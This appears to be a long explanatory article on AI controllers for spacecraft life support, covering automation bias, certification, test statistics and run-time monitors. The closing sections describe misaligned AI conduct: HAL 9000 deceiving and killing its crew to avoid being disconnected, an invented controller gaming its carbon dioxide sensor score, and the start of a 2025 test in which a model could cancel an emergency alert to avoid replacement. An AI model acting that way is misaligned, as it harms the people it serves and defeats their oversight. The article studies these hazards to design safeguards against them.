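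Workload generally rose with the communication delay for both the crew and the controllers. The added tools reduced it, and with them the crew's workload stayed level or fell as the delay grew from 50 to 300 seconds. This may be because people stop waiting for an answer when the delay is long enough, and good tools let them keep working. But workload ratings do not measure whether a crew would have saved the ship, and 300 seconds is near the short end of the range for Mars. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, a systematic review, found few studies of how people solve problems at the longest Mars delays.

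*Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) used a delay of 20 minutes each way during a 21-day simulated mission, but measured the performance of the controllers rather than the crew. In one comparison, controllers completed all of the tasks in real time but only 16.7% with the delay. The study was exploratory, and some of the drop may have come from exchanges that ran out of time, which could also happen in a real emergency.

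In 2014 the Autonomous Mission Operations project moved to the space station and put astronauts in charge of an analyser that measures organic carbon in the recycled drinking water. Flight controllers had normally reviewed the results and chosen the next step. For about seven months the crew did this successfully, using software that interpreted the readings and diagnosed faults. The trial had no comparison group, and water quality usually changes slowly enough to leave days for a decision. The result supports giving crews more work of this kind, but it provides little evidence about how they would handle a fault that required a response within ten minutes.

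Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant from Texas A&M University, is meant to help a crew detect, diagnose and fix more urgent faults in life-support equipment. Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) gave 12 participants five faults to handle with the assistant and five without it. Participants resolved more faults in less time with the assistant and reported a lower mental workload. Their overall awareness of the situation did not change significantly, although their ratings for understanding improved.

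*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, 2022) apparently describes the same trial. The participants had backgrounds in science or engineering, and their average age was 24.8. One of the faults was a failed carbon dioxide remover. Comparing each person with and without the assistant is a sound design for a small group. But the experiment measured speed, success, workload and awareness, not what people do when the assistant is wrong.

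*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, 2022) reports that the researchers also took the virtual assistant Daphne to HERA, NASA's simulated spacecraft habitat in Houston, a more realistic setting because the crew lives there for weeks. Texas A&M Engineering concedes that Daphne might not be ready for a trip to Mars yet.

The AMADEE-24 field study compared an AI assistant with help from the ground. In 2024, six analog astronauts spent four weeks in Armenia living and working as the crew of a simulated space mission. For *Staying Alive*, Bhatia, Schirm and colleagues (2024) had them maintain and troubleshoot a simulated photobioreactor, a vessel in which organisms such as algae turn carbon dioxide into oxygen. The crew worked with no support, with an AI chatbot, with a support centre whose messages took 10 minutes to arrive, or with both the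 chatbot and the centre. The centre could send only text, according to *Digital Twin for Analog Mars Missions*.

This is the right comparison for a Mars mission, where the alternative to an onboard assistant is slow advice from experts. The workshop abstract by Bhatia and colleagues contains no results. The experiment had six people and four conditions, so it could have detected only large differences.

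### What happens to people who rely on an aid

People have less reason to check an assistant that is usually right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured this effect in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch, and gave some of them a computer aid that announced important events. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

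These figures allow a rough test of whether an aid improves detection overall. If the aid catches a fraction *c* of faults and people catch 59% of the rest,

*share of faults caught = c + (1 − c) × 0.59*

With an aid that catches 95% of faults, a person and the aid together would catch 98%, barely more than the 97% that people caught alone. With an aid that catches 90%, they would catch only 96%. The aid would have to catch about 93% to break even. The students had only a few gauges to watch, so four astronauts facing thousands of readings would do much worse than 97% on their own, and an aid would help them more. Even so, the calculation shows why designers should test the crew and the aid together rather than just add up their separate scores.

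In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied 24 participants' over-reliance on an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft life support system. The participants did not check the aid's advice thoroughly enough, and those who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more carefully later, although this did not fully prevent errors. Drills on the Mars craft should therefore include wrong advice from the assistant.

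Loss of skill is a slower problem. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning had held up fairly well despite little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If life support is similar, an astronaut who remembers how to turn a valve may still not work out which one to turn. Practice should concentrate on diagnosis, with the assistant switched off.

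### What astronauts say they would accept

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of NASA's astronauts and analog astronauts about AI on long missions. Of the 123 people invited, 27 began the survey and 25 finished it. Eight of the 27 had flown in space, and 17 were analog astronauts.

None of the respondents preferred fully autonomous AI. They could choose more than one role for it, and 59% chose collaboration with people while 52% chose a tool for people to use. Across the four scenarios, which included a failed carbon dioxide remover and a punctured hull, the most popular choice was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision. Nearly everyone wanted a human override available at all times. Respondents would accept only minimal risk from an AI failure in life support, but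 some would accept moderate or severe risk in scientific experiments.

Respondents wanted greater reliability in more dangerous scenarios. In one, 92% wanted the AI to be at least 99% free of errors. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes 259,200 decisions in 900 days, so a 1% error rate would mean about 2,600 wrong decisions, or nearly three a day. A designer would have to turn the respondents' preference into a far tighter limit on dangerous errors per mission.

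Up to 84% of respondents, depending on the scenario, wanted fully explainable decisions. Military Aerospace's *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* reports that NASA also wants explanations that people can understand, and that its demonstrations include carbon dioxide scrubbers. But not every respondent required explanations. One would be more comfortable with a system that outperformed humans, even if it could not explain every decision. Another wanted the AI frozen before flight so that engineers on the ground could test an identical copy.

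Anderson's margin of error of 17.6 percentage points assumes that the 25 respondents were a random sample, but they were volunteers, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey is good evidence that some future users would resist an autonomous life-support controller, but it does not show whether their preferred arrangement is safer. The students in the 1999 experiment also had the final say over their aid, and they often failed to exercise it.

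Buckland (2022) warns against the opposite mistake, listing the belief that "Artificial Intelligence will address anomalies" among four erroneous assumptions about Mars missions. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the warning is now a less reliable guide to what they can diagnose, but it still applies to a crew that has no other way to find or fix a fault.

### Does a human backup make the craft safer?

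Of the famous rescues by people in spaceflight, Gemini 8 comes closest to a pure case of a successful override. On 16 March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott had docked with an uncrewed target vehicle, the Agena, when the joined craft began to roll. They were out of contact with the ground. Houston had earlier warned them of possible trouble with the Agena, so they undocked. The spin then worsened to about one turn a second, because the fault was a thruster stuck on in their own capsule. Armstrong shut down the main thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry.

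The crew noticed the problem immediately but at first misdiagnosed it, which nearly killed them. They survived because the separate re-entry control system had its own thrusters and fuel, and because Armstrong could use it before the spin made him black out. If switching to that system had depended on the failed circuit, his skill would not have helped.

After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in April 1970, the three astronauts sheltered in a lunar module designed for two. Its round carbon dioxide canisters could not last the journey home, and the command module's spare canisters were square and did not fit. Engineers in Houston designed an adapter using hoses, plastic bags, cardboard and tape that they knew were aboard. The crew built it from instructions read over the radio, and the carbon dioxide level fell.

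No automatic system of any period would have improvised that filter, so the rescue is strong evidence for keeping people involved. But people on the ground did most of the inventing. A Mars crew could still receive such help, since the gas built up over many hours and written instructions could arrive in time. The rescue would be much harder to repeat if the crew had only an hour to respond.

Boeing's Starliner capsule needed both its pilot and ground controllers on its first crewed flight. Tribou describes the mission's helium leaks in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. Thrusters also failed as the capsule approached the space station on 6 June 2024. The capsule's software stopped using five of them, and Barry Wilmore took manual control. He later said he could no longer fully control the capsule's motion in every direction. Controllers asked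 him to take his hands off the controls while they reset and test-fired the thrusters. They recovered four of the five, and Starliner docked automatically.

Wilmore's flying gained time, but it could not make up for the thrusters that the software had disabled. The crew of a craft near Mars would have to reset the thrusters themselves. For life support, the equivalent would be a hand switch that starts a carbon dioxide remover even after the recovery software has marked it as failed, provided its vacuum valves are closed.

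The collision at the Russian station Mir is the best-known case of manual control going wrong. On 25 June 1997, the commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was steering a Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control. Russia was testing this method partly because it wanted to depend less on the Ukrainian-made automatic docking system. The automatic system's radar was off, so Tsibliyev had no direct display of range and speed and had to judge them from a television picture in which the station was hard to see against the clouds. He had trained on the ground before his launch more than four months earlier. The cargo ship came in too fast and hit the Spektr module, which began to leak.

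Several conditions for a working override were missing. By the time Tsibliyev could tell that the approach was going wrong, the roughly seven-tonne ship was too close to stop. The accident shows that putting a person in control can add a hazard when the person has less information than the machine had. Because it happened during a planned test, not an emergency, it does not show that he should have left a failing computer in charge.

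The same crew then saved the station by cutting or disconnecting the cables that ran through Spektr's hatchway and sealing it after they felt the pressure drop. An automatic hatch would have jammed on the cables. People caused the leak and stopped it within the same hour. They failed at first and then succeeded largely because of differences in what they could see and how much time they had.

These four cases don't show how often human control helps, because people remember rescues and crashes, but nobody keeps a list of the times when an astronaut left a working system alone or interfered with it harmlessly. The cases do suggest that a person is a good backup for unforeseen problems that leave some time to respond, but a poor substitute for a fast automatic system that still works.

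### When nobody can respond

All of these safeguards fail if the crew is unconscious, ill or confused. On 30 June 1971, a valve on the Soyuz 11 capsule opened too early during preparations for the return to Earth, and the air escaped. The three cosmonauts had no pressure suits. They could close the valve by hand, but this manual override took longer than the seconds they had before losing consciousness, and all three died.

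The leak formula gives a similar limit for the imaginary Mars craft. A hole 50 mm across would lower the pressure in a 100-cubic-metre cabin to about 38 kPa in just over four minutes. That is the air pressure at 7,600 metres, where an unacclimatised person can act usefully for only three to five minutes. A crew that needs ten minutes to wake up and reach a valve would be too late, so the craft has to close off the leak automatically.

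Slower failures are hard to notice because someone short of oxygen often feels well, or even cheerful, while their judgement fails. The crew should therefore not be able to cancel a low-oxygen alarm permanently just by pressing a button. The alarm could return every few minutes until an independent sensor shows that the air is safe. It could also require a simple task, such as entering a displayed number, to check that the person is alert.

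If nobody answers an alarm, the computer should act after a delay that depends on the time to effect. When carbon dioxide passes 3 mmHg in the 100-cubic-metre cabin, the crew still has more than 17 hours before the emergency limit, so the craft could wait 30 minutes for an answer and then start the second remover. If the crew was only asleep, the mistake wastes some electricity. The computer should not be allowed to do anything hard to reverse, such as venting a module, just because an alarm went unanswered.

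Rules that require two people can also fail when crew members are incapacitated. On this craft, a second crew member must confirm any command to vent a module, for example to put out a fire. If smoke has overcome three of the four astronauts, the fourth cannot vent the module. The designer could let one person confirm the command twice, a minute apart, after the other three have failed to answer an alarm. The vent's other safeguards would still apply.

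## Testing a learned component before it controls anything

When nobody answers an alarm, the spacecraft's software has to act alone, so engineers must test it thoroughly before launch. Their well-established methods for testing software written by people work poorly for a learned component, because its behaviour comes from training data.

### Why tracing requirements to code is not enough

NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions* lists the evidence that developers must supply for a crewed craft. They have to trace each hazard to a requirement, then to the design, the code and a test. If the hazard is too much oxygen, the requirement might be to close the supply valve when oxygen pressure rises above 23 kPa. A few lines of code can do that, and a test can check that the valve closes at a reading of 23.1 kPa. A reviewer can read those lines and ask what happens if the sensor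 fails.

NASA also expects tests to cover all the safety-critical code under a demanding rule called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program opens the oxygen valve if oxygen is low and there is either no fire alarm or a crew override. Four tests are enough:

| Oxygen low? | Fire alarm? | Crew override? | Valve |
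|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Opens |
| No | No | No | Stays closed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stays closed |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Opens |

Suppose a small neural network replaced that program, taking eight readings and passing them through two layers of 64 units. Its behaviour would depend on 4,801 learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement on its own. The code only multiplies, adds and sets negative results to zero, so one ordinary set of readings would probably exercise every line and both outcomes of its only decision, whether a result is negative. Engineers could report 100% coverage after that single test and know almost nothing about when the valve opens.

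Retraining makes this worse because correcting one mistake may change all 4,801 numbers in the network, and with them its response to situations it used to handle well. By contrast, a programmer who corrects one rule can usually say which other rules the change affects. NASA requires proof that the version that flies is exactly the one engineers tested, which in practice means freezing the network before the final tests.

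For small networks, mathematical proof can establish more than testing can. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved several properties of networks with 300 units, built for an experimental system that keeps aircraft from colliding. A similar proof could show that the oxygen network commands "closed" for every combination of readings in which oxygen is above 23 kPa. It could not show that the readings are accurate or that 23 kPa is the right limit. Proofs also become much harder as networks grow.

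### What the standards ask for instead

Several entries in NASA's checklist cover AI. Developers must show that every use of AI in flight software was approved before deployment, that AI in critical software is transparent, and that any confidence level the AI displays for a critical decision is correct. If a controller displays 99% confidence on each of 1,000 decisions, about ten should turn out wrong. If 50 do, a crew relying on that figure would trust the controller too much. Supporting a displayed confidence of 99.99% would take about 30,000 decisions without an error. The entries set no numerical threshold, so each programme has to argue for one.

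The joint standards body of European space agencies and companies published a machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, in November 2024. It gives guidance on developing and checking learned software, but as a handbook it does not impose requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published more detailed guidance in 2024, built around "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. Developers define the conditions in which the component will work, then show that both the training data and separate test data cover them. For the oxygen controller, the conditions might include two to four people, cabin pressures from 70 to 103 kPa, and either a working or a failed generator. If none of the recordings has two people aboard with a failed generator, the developers must collect or simulate data for that case, or forbid the controller to operate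 in it.

EASA's guidance covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). It leaves reinforcement learning and more independent automation (Level 3) for later. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and invited comments into early 2026. The SAE G-34 committee and its European counterpart, EUROCAE WG-114, have been drafting a joint process standard for learned components in aircraft. Their draft focuses on components that engineers train on labelled examples and freeze before use.

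Spacecraft designers don't have to follow any of these aviation documents, but the documents are still the best available model for a controller that advises the crew. They are less useful for a controller that learned by trial and error and would run the oxygen supply while the crew sleeps.

### How many hours of testing would be enough

An obvious alternative is to run the component for a long time and count its failures. If dangerous failures come at random at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is *e^(−λn)*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a failure-free run would still happen 5% of the time:

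*e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n*

The 3T software ran for 73 days, or 1,752 hours, during NASA's 1997 chamber test. If it made no dangerous error in that time, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 580 hours. At that rate, a 900-day mission would have about 37 dangerous failures. The real rate could be far lower, but a 73-day test is too short to show that.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one test rig |
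|---|---|---|
| 1 in 580 hours | 1,750 | 73 days |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in 21.6 million hours (a 0.1% chance in 900 days) | 65 million | 7,400 years |

A single failure during the test raises the 342 years of testing to about 540. If the engineers retrain the component to remove the failure, they have a new component and the test must start over.

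Conventional controllers haven't had 342 years of testing either. Engineers trust a pressure regulator's program partly because it is short enough to read and partly because similar programs have flown before. Much less evidence of these kinds is available for a learned component, so the statistics from testing matter more.

Running 342 rigs for one year would supply the required test hours, at great expense, but if all the volunteers were healthy, the test would produce almost no data about a sick crew.

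### What simulation and injected faults add

A hundred computers, each simulating a cabin 1,000 times faster than real time, would complete 3 million hours of testing in 30 hours. But the resulting bound applies only to the simulated cabin. If the programmers left out corrosion, those 3 million hours, or 342 years, will not test how the controller handles it. NASA therefore requires evidence that the models used to qualify flight software are valid, and warns that unvalidated models can hide defects and create false confidence.

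Simulating a whole life-support system also requires compromise. A simple model may leave out how one unit affects another, such as how a cooling unit affects the carbon dioxide remover it feeds with air. Including all these effects may make the model too slow to simulate millions of hours of operation, and requires measurements that nobody has.

Engineers usually combine several kinds of test. Gialich's *Flight Software at AstroForge* describes how AstroForge, an American asteroid-mining company, tests the conventional software for its DeepSpace-2 spacecraft. In software-in-the-loop tests, simulators stand in for the computer, the sensors and the physics. The company runs several of these tests in parallel on every change to the code. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the software runs on the real flight computers with some of the real electronics, which shows how long it takes to read a sensor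 or move an actuator. The company has only one rig for these tests and runs automated tests on it a couple of times a day.

Software-only tests also let engineers try faults that would be dangerous to create on real equipment. Gialich's example is a failing battery, which could start a fire in the laboratory. A life support example could be hydrogen leaking into oxygen.

Deliberately causing a fault, called fault injection, can give much stronger evidence about how a controller handles that fault than waiting for it to occur during a trial. Suppose the oxygen valve jams once in ten years. A 73-day chamber trial has only about a 2% chance of including a jam, but engineers could cause 3,000 jams on a rig, at half an hour each, in about 63 days. If the controller handled them all safely, the same 3/*n* rule would put its chance of mishandling a jam below 1 in 1,000. With one jam every ten years,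 it would then respond dangerously to a jam less than once in 10,000 years.

That result assumes the injected jams resemble real ones. Combinations of faults are harder to cover. Thirty kinds of fault make 435 pairs, and running 3,000 half-hour tests of each pair would take one rig about 74 years, so most of those tests have to be run in the simulator instead.

Fault-injection tests cover only the faults that engineers think of. Before 2007, few engineers would have thought to test for a corroded "power off" line to all three Russian computers. A controller that passes every test can be trusted to handle the injected faults, but the designer still needs protection that works whatever the cause of a failure.

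### Controllers that learned on simulated life support

Reinforcement learning depends on simulation more than any other method because it learns by trial and error, which could kill the crew if done on a working life support system. Jones lists it among 22 AI techniques suggested for automation. In 2004 Theresa Klein, Devika Subramanian and colleagues tried it on BioSim, a simulated habitat with a crew, crops, air and water recycling, waste incineration and power. Their controllers adjusted the flow of resources between these parts and chose when to plant crops. Attempts scored higher when the mission lasted longer.

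The learned controllers kept the simulated mission going longer than controllers written by human experts, partly by exploiting nonlinearities in the system, where the output is not proportional to the input. Some nonlinearities are real. For example, crops grow faster with more light only up to a point, and a controller that learns where that point is can save power.

A controller may also learn to exploit flaws that exist only in the simulator. If the simulator updates once an hour and counts the crew as safe when oxygen is adequate at each update, the controller could learn to let oxygen drop in between. If simulated valves never wear out, it might learn to open and close one every minute to keep oxygen slightly steadier. A real valve built for 100,000 cycles would reach that number in 69 days.

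These two tricks are hypothetical, and nothing suggests that the 2004 controllers relied on them. But engineers can't tell from a score alone whether a controller found a clever strategy or a loophole. They can check by running the controller in a second simulator written by another team, or by changing the first simulator's constants by about 10%. If the controller loses its advantage over the expert's design, that advantage probably came from the simulator. Otherwise, the next step is to test it on real hardware, paying close attention to wear and to what happens between sensor readings.

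Learned control has since been used in orbit on uncrewed craft. AFRL (2026), the US Air Force's research laboratory, reported that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small box-shaped satellite, without human intervention. This is an advance over AI that only manages a satellite's sensors or payload. However, the demonstration took place within a single orbit, or roughly 95 minutes. By the 3/*n* rule, that would show only that failures come less often than about twice an hour.

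Pointing a satellite is also easier to simulate than life support. The physics of a rotating satellite is well known, while a carbon dioxide remover's performance depends on ageing chemicals, dust, moisture and changes to the crew's exercise plans. Success in orientation control is therefore encouraging for the method, but it provides little evidence about how the method would perform in controlling cabin air.

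### Run-time assurance on an oxygen valve

In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) describes deep-space craft designers as choosing between rule-based autonomy, which is certifiable but brittle, and learned autonomy, which is capable but hard to verify. Shojaei proposes using both, with a learned guidance system inside a verified shield. This is a form of run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor replaces a complex controller's output when that output would breach safe limits.

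On the imaginary Mars craft, the arrangement could work like this for the valve that feeds oxygen into the cabin:

1. The learned controller reads the oxygen level, the exercise schedule and the power forecast, and proposes a valve opening, such as 12%.
2. The monitor checks its own oxygen sensors, the valve's position and the age of the command.
3. If oxygen is between 19 and 22.9 kPa and the command is less than ten seconds old, the monitor passes the command to the valve.
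4. Otherwise, it disconnects the learned controller and connects the fallback, a thermostat-like circuit that opens the valve at 20 kPa and closes it at 21.5.
5. The fallback stays in charge until a crew member has reviewed the cause and reconnected the learned controller.

The upper limit has to leave room for delays. Suppose that oxygen must never exceed 24 kPa because of the fire risk, and that the fully open valve admits 10 kg an hour. In the 100-cubic-metre cabin, this raises the oxygen pressure by 0.128 kPa a minute. If mixing, sensing and closing the valve take six minutes in total, and the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 kPa,

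*switching limit = 24 − (6 × 0.128) − 0.3 ≈ 22.9 kPa*

With a slower sensor or a larger valve, the maximum oxygen pressure would have to be set lower. The minimum is less demanding because four people lower the pressure by only about 0.1 kPa an hour with the valve closed. Even at 19 kPa, the crew has more than a day before it reaches 16 kPa.

Run-time assurance greatly reduces how much anyone has to prove about the learned controller. Suppose testing has shown only that the controller fails less than once in 580 hours, and that the monitor and fallback together miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those failures. The whole system then fails less than once in 5.8 million hours. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a miss, which is practical when the monitor and fallback consist of a small program and a simple valve.

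As with redundant computers, this depends on the controller and monitor failing independently. A shared oxygen sensor could easily cause 1% of the learned controller's failures to also defeat the monitor. In that case, the upper bound on dangerous failures becomes about one per 58,000 hours, and the chance of at least one over 900 days could be as high as 31%.

| Part | How it can fail | Protection |
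|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | It does harm inside the limits, such as by wearing out the valve | A separate limit on valve movements per day |
| Monitor | Its sensor reads low, or its limits are wrong | Three sensors of its own, and limits that a separate team has checked |
| Switching rule | It switches too late, or flips back and forth between controllers | A margin for delays, and no automatic return to the learned controller |
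| Fallback | It has a hidden fault after months of idleness, or nothing left to work with | A weekly turn in charge, and a protected reserve of oxygen |

In the least obvious problem, shown in the last row, the monitor may keep the cabin's oxygen at the right level while the learned controller empties the storage tank. When the fallback takes over and opens the valve, no oxygen comes out. If restoring the oxygen generator could take two days, the monitor should also take control whenever the tank falls to 6.7 kg, the amount four people breathe in that time. None of these parts can help if the valve is stuck, so the crew still needs a hand valve on a separate line.

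The general idea has a good record in aircraft. Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried software that takes control when the pilot is about to hit the ground, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then hands control back. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The software overrides a person rather than a learned component, but it does not depend on why the aircraft is heading for the ground. Pulling up takes only seconds, however, while the oxygen fallback might have to regulate the cabin for months.

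There is less evidence from space. Advanced Space operates CAPSTONE, a small uncrewed spacecraft near the Moon, and uploaded to it a neural network that designs manoeuvres. The first experiment accidentally triggered a software failure, which tested the error handling. In the second, the network designed a manoeuvre and a separate onboard safety check validated it. Both parts worked, but two experiments cannot show how often the check would catch a bad design.

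### Releasing it in stages

Even with a monitor in place, the learned controller should gain authority gradually. The criteria below are examples for the oxygen valve, and a real programme would set its own before the tests began.

| Stage | What the learned controller does | Criteria for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Proposes commands for recorded and simulated data | No dangerous proposal in 3,000 injected examples of each major fault |
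| Shadow mode | Proposes commands live, but nothing carries them out | 180 days without a dangerous proposal, and an explanation for every large disagreement with the existing controller |
| Advice | Shows its proposals to people, who decide | Crews reject all of 59 deliberately wrong proposals mixed in with good ones |
| Limited command | Moves the valve between 0 and 20% while someone is awake, with the monitor active | A year with no dangerous command and no unexplained takeover by the monitor |

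Replaying recorded data through a learned controller takes little effort, and engineers can repeat the test after every change. But the recordings show only what happened under the old controller. Once the learned controller proposes a different action, the readings that follow don't show what that action would have caused. A simulator can estimate those effects, subject to its own limitations.

Shadow mode adds real sensors, real timing and unplanned faults. Running for 180 days, or 4,320 hours, without a dangerous proposal gives an upper bound of one dangerous proposal per 1,440 hours. If the controller makes a proposal every five minutes and 1% of them differ greatly from the existing controller's, engineers will have 518 disagreements to explain, about three a day. This is a lot of work, but engineers will learn the most from it, since some disagreements will turn out to be the existing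 controller's mistakes. Shadow mode still can't show how the cabin would respond to the proposals, and it provides weaker evidence about an AI agent that might act differently once its commands take effect.

The advice stage tests the crew as well as the software. If the crew rejected all of 59 wrong proposals presented in drills, that would show with 95% confidence that they accept fewer than 5% of such proposals. The drills would have to spread them over months, or the crew would start to expect them. Boeing (2026) has built a prototype for uncrewed craft that could inform this stage. It detects unusual behaviour, runs quick self-checks, summarises the problem and suggests fixes. Boeing wants later systems to carry out safe, preset steps when a craft cannot reach the ground. Restricting the software to a list of approved steps would suit life support too, because engineers can test every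 step on the list.

Limited command is the first stage in which the controller's own actions change the readings it receives, so small errors can compound in ways that no earlier stage could reveal. The best place for this stage is a station near Earth, with a conventional controller ready to take over, a ground team watching and a docked capsule in which the crew can leave.

If the component is retrained at any stage, the new version should go back to replay. Programme managers will find this frustrating after a year of good results and will be tempted to call the change minor. A compromise is to repeat all the injected faults but shorten the shadow period if the new version's proposals closely match the old one's. This saves time but gives weaker evidence about rare situations.

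### AstroForge's planned shadow flight

AstroForge plans to try two of these stages on uncrewed spacecraft. The company's own AI model, Solo, works on top of its conventional flight software. Solo monitors about 2,500 sensors, looks for anomalies and decides what to do next, according to Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA*. On DeepSpace-2, Solo will run in shadow mode, proposing decisions that the spacecraft does not carry out, while engineers keep control.

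The next mission, Autonomy-1, would give Solo command. AstroForge intends the spacecraft to fly its whole mission after separating from the rocket "without a single command from the ground" (quoted in Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). It would also operate a NASA instrument for studying the Sun.

AstroForge has already moved the launch from the fourth quarter of 2026, the date in its *DeepSpace-2* page, to 2027 in its later *Payload Opportunities* page. The spacecraft is to travel with IM-3, a lunar mission by the American company Intuitive Machines. IM-3 is due to launch in March or April 2027, according to Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook*.

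If Autonomy-1 also flies in 2027, Solo will have had at most about nine months in shadow mode. If it made no dangerous proposals in those 6,600 hours, the upper bound on their rate would be about 1 in 2,200 hours. DeepSpace-2 needs about a year to reach its asteroid, so Autonomy-1 would launch before Solo had been through the busiest part of the earlier mission. This may be acceptable for Autonomy-1, which will study the Sun and not approach an asteroid, but it would be a poor precedent for life support, where the rare, busy moments matter most.

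Distance also limits how closely engineers can follow a shadow test. Gialich puts DeepSpace-2's data rate from 20 million kilometres at about 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, one snapshot of 2,500 sensors, at 16 bits each, would take 40 seconds to send. The spacecraft will therefore be able to send only some of Solo's proposals and readings, and a poor selection could leave out the evidence of a mistake. A Mars craft would have a faster link but many more readings, so it should keep its full shadow log on board until engineers have reviewed it.

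DeepSpace-2 has a simpler layer beneath its main computers, made up of two radiation-hardened microcontrollers that manage power, heaters and radios. They can restart a flight computer that reports errors or goes silent. If power runs very low, the spacecraft turns off its flight computers and runs only what it needs to survive. Gialich writes that it is mostly "passively safe" in that condition, so it can wait for help from Earth. A crew would need breathable air during that wait, so the simple layer on a crewed spacecraft also has to maintain the air supply.

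## When an AI controller pursues the wrong goal

A basic air supply that runs without the main computers protects the crew when those computers break down. It also helps when a computer works as built but pursues a goal other than the crew's needs. This problem is harder to detect than a breakdown because the computer passes its self-checks, its redundant copies produce the same outputs and its displays look normal.

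### HAL 9000's conflicting orders

The best-known example is the fictional HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spacecraft Discovery on its way to Jupiter in Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *AI Pilots*, a Space Ambition newsletter article, lists life support, navigation, mission planning, fault detection and conversation among HAL's functions. Three of the five astronauts are hibernating, so it is convenient to have one computer that receives every reading and can operate every system.

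HAL reports a fault in the antenna equipment, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong with the part. They discuss disconnecting HAL, which follows the conversation by reading their lips. HAL then kills Frank Poole while he is outside the ship, refuses to let David Bowman back in, and switches off life support for the three hibernating astronauts. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock that he can open by hand, then shuts HAL down by pulling out its modules.

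Clarke explained HAL's behavior in his 1968 novel, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and more fully in the 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*. HAL's designers built it to process information without distortion or concealment, but officials then ordered it to hide the mission's real purpose from Bowman and Poole. Killing the crew would satisfy both instructions, because HAL would have nobody left to deceive.

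HAL both ran the ship and reported on its condition. To check HAL's report of a fault, an astronaut had to go outside in a pod that HAL could also control. A real spacecraft could have the same design flaw, though the story is not evidence of how likely real AI models are to behave as HAL did.

### Clean air for the sensor, stale air for the crew

A controller can endanger a crew if its designers measured the wrong thing, even when no orders conflict. Suppose engineers train a controller to ventilate the imaginary Mars craft, and its score rises as the reading on the cabin's carbon dioxide sensor falls. The controller moves dampers, the flaps that divide the air between the main cabin and four closed sleeping berths of 2 cubic metres each. The sensor is near a vent that delivers clean air from the carbon dioxide remover.

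If a sleeping astronaut exhales carbon dioxide at two-thirds of the daily average rate, the level in a berth settles at about

*level in the berth = level in the cabin + 12 / airflow*

with levels in mmHg and airflow in cubic metres an hour. With the cabin at 2 mmHg and an airflow of 24, the berth is at 2.5 mmHg. During training, the controller discovers that it can improve its score by nearly closing the berths' dampers and sending the air past the sensor instead.

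| | Air shared with the berths | Air sent past the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Airflow into each berth | 24 m³ an hour | 1.2 m³ an hour |
| Reading at the sensor | 2 mmHg | 0.5 mmHg |
| Actual level in a berth | 2.5 mmHg | 12 mmHg |

The controller's score has improved, but the crew is breathing air with carbon dioxide at four times NASA's one-hour limit. Each berth passes that limit about five minutes after the dampers move and reaches 11 mmHg in just under four hours. The astronauts may wake with headaches and struggle to think clearly enough to find the cause.

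Many of the usual protections would miss this. The fans are turning at normal speed, and redundant computers running the same trained network would all issue the same command. Run-time assurance would not help if its monitor used the same sensor. Even measuring the gas the remover collects would reveal the problem only briefly, because once the level in the berths settles, the remover again collects as much as the crew exhales.

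A carbon dioxide sensor in each berth or an airflow gauge in each berth's duct would expose the problem within minutes. At least one of these measurements should go straight to an alarm and stay out of the controller's score. If engineers added every berth sensor to the score, the controller might learn to blow clean air at those too.

Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats the purpose. The cabin example is invented, but Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute point to a large literature on this and related problems in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025).

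### The emergency-alert test of June 2025

In June 2025, the American AI company Anthropic published tests of whether language models acting as agents would harm people to reach a goal or avoid replacement. In one scenario, an executive who was about to replace the model with one that had different goals became trapped in a server room, where the temperature was 67 °C and the oxygen level had dropped to 15.4%. An automatic system alerted the emergency services, but the model had a tool that could cancel the alert. Anthropic had instructed the model to promote American interests.

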